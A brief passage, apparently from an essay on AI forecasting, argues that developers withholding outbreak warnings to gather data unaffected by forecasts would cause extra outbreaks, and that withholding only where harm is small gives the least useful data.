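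Withholding outbreak warnings would cause extra outbreaks, just as erasing them would. Developers could withhold forecasts only on questions where this does little harm, but forecasts often have little effect on the outcomes of those questions, so data unaffected by forecasts would be least useful there.
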